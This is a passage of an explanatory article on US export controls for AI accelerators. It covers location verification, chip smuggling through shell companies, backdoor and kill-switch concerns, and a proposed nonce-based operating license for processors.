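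The software covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at that point, less than 3 percent of TechInsights' estimate of Nvidia's shipments in 2023 alone. The new rule will raise the number, but it covers only customers that are AI cloud providers, and buyers who use a shell company may never reveal who they are. Bloomberg has reported that the sales Nvidia disclosed to the government for one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, fell about 50,000 chips short. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. The company says it complies with export law.

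### When a chip does not answer

Suppose the company in the opening example had accepted ping checks, and eight of its accelerators stop responding. They could be on their way to China, or a technician could have changed a firewall setting. The House committee's March 2026 text obliged Commerce to require that its export bureau be notified, after a reasonable time for repairs, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include this requirement.

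The bureau could then demand records, try to verify the chips' location and penalize anyone who had broken export law. None of these steps would stop the eight accelerators from computing. Under a usage license, they would halt when their allowance ran out, whether or not anyone investigated. The chips' operation does not depend on the ping, so an owner who took possession illegally can ignore it.

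Location reports can still limit smuggling by revealing it early. Transformer notes that diversion typically happens in transit, so the diverted chips never come online at the approved address. If a front company bought 2,000 accelerators a month, a monthly check might expose it after two shipments, or 4,000 chips, while a yearly audit might let through 24,000.

The threat of exposure does little to deter smugglers who use shell companies in third countries. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that these companies relabel the chips, ship them to China and disappear. The final owner in China is outside the Commerce Department's reach.

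### Backdoors and the danger of an off switch

In late July 2025, before any law required location tracking, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways for the United States to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that they could.

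In August Nvidia stated publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and never should. Its chief security officer wrote that building them in "would be a gift to hackers". The company had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since foreign buyers who distrust American chips may turn to Huawei. The publication Transformer pointed out that neither the Act nor delay-based checks required a kill switch.

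The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects to tracking itself, arguing that mandatory location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. Any extra program that communicates with an outside server does give intruders something more to attack, which is a reason to keep the program small and review its code. But the chip would respond to a challenge from the server, not carry out its commands.

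Nvidia's argument is stronger against a remote kill switch, which would let outsiders send a chip a command that its owner cannot refuse. Anyone who stole the credentials, or bribed the person who held them, could shut down a country's AI data centers in minutes. The danger would last as long as the chips were in use, yet smugglers could avoid the switch by disconnecting their chips from the network.

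A license tied to a nonce doesn't need that channel, because the owner or a courier can carry the chip's request and the signed reply.

| | Remote kill switch | License tied to a nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the chip | Needed at all times | None needed |
| What a thief with the signing key can do | Turn chips off | Keep chips running |
| What happens if communication fails | Chips keep running | Chips stop once their allowance is used up |
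| How the government stops a chip | By sending a command | By declining to sign |

This largely addresses the concern about hackers taking control of chips, but an attacker could still stop them by targeting the issuer. If intruders disabled its signing service for longer than the licenses lasted, every licensed accelerator would halt, including those in hospitals and banks. With a week's allowance, the issuer would have up to a week to recover, whereas a kill switch would leave no such time. Several independent signing sites would reduce the risk further.

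The reply does not address the concerns of a customer worried about the American government. The scheme's purpose is to create the power to withhold a license, and a foreign ministry would be right to treat that power as leverage over any data center that depended on such chips. China's regulator would have a much stronger complaint about a usage license than it had about tracking. Putting the issuer under the joint control of several countries might ease that concern for some buyers, but the United States could then no longer cut off chips on its own.

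### Foster's plan for an operating license

Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, wants to go further than the Act. Infobae reports that he will propose a bill in 2027 requiring licenses to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its license before it connects. The idea dates to at least his 2025 plans, which a headline in HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* called "boot locks". The bill he later cosponsored required only location checks.

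*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster's party will control both chambers from January 2027, and Foster expects the Megaspeed affair to keep political pressure on chipmakers. He had not introduced a bill by early December 2026, and much depends on what "before it connects" turns out to mean. A processor that never joined a network might escape the check, and one that checked only on joining would not enforce a license that lapsed later, whereas Petrie's firmware design would.

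The Chip Security Act would supply part of such a scheme by letting Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, which an issuer could consult before signing a license. Commerce could also require a successful ping before each renewal, so that the license of a chip in the wrong country would expire. Chipmakers would have to build the mechanism that halts the chip. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. If Congress passed Foster's bill in 2027 and existing circuits could not do the job, the first accelerators with a new lock would probably appear in 2029 or 2030.
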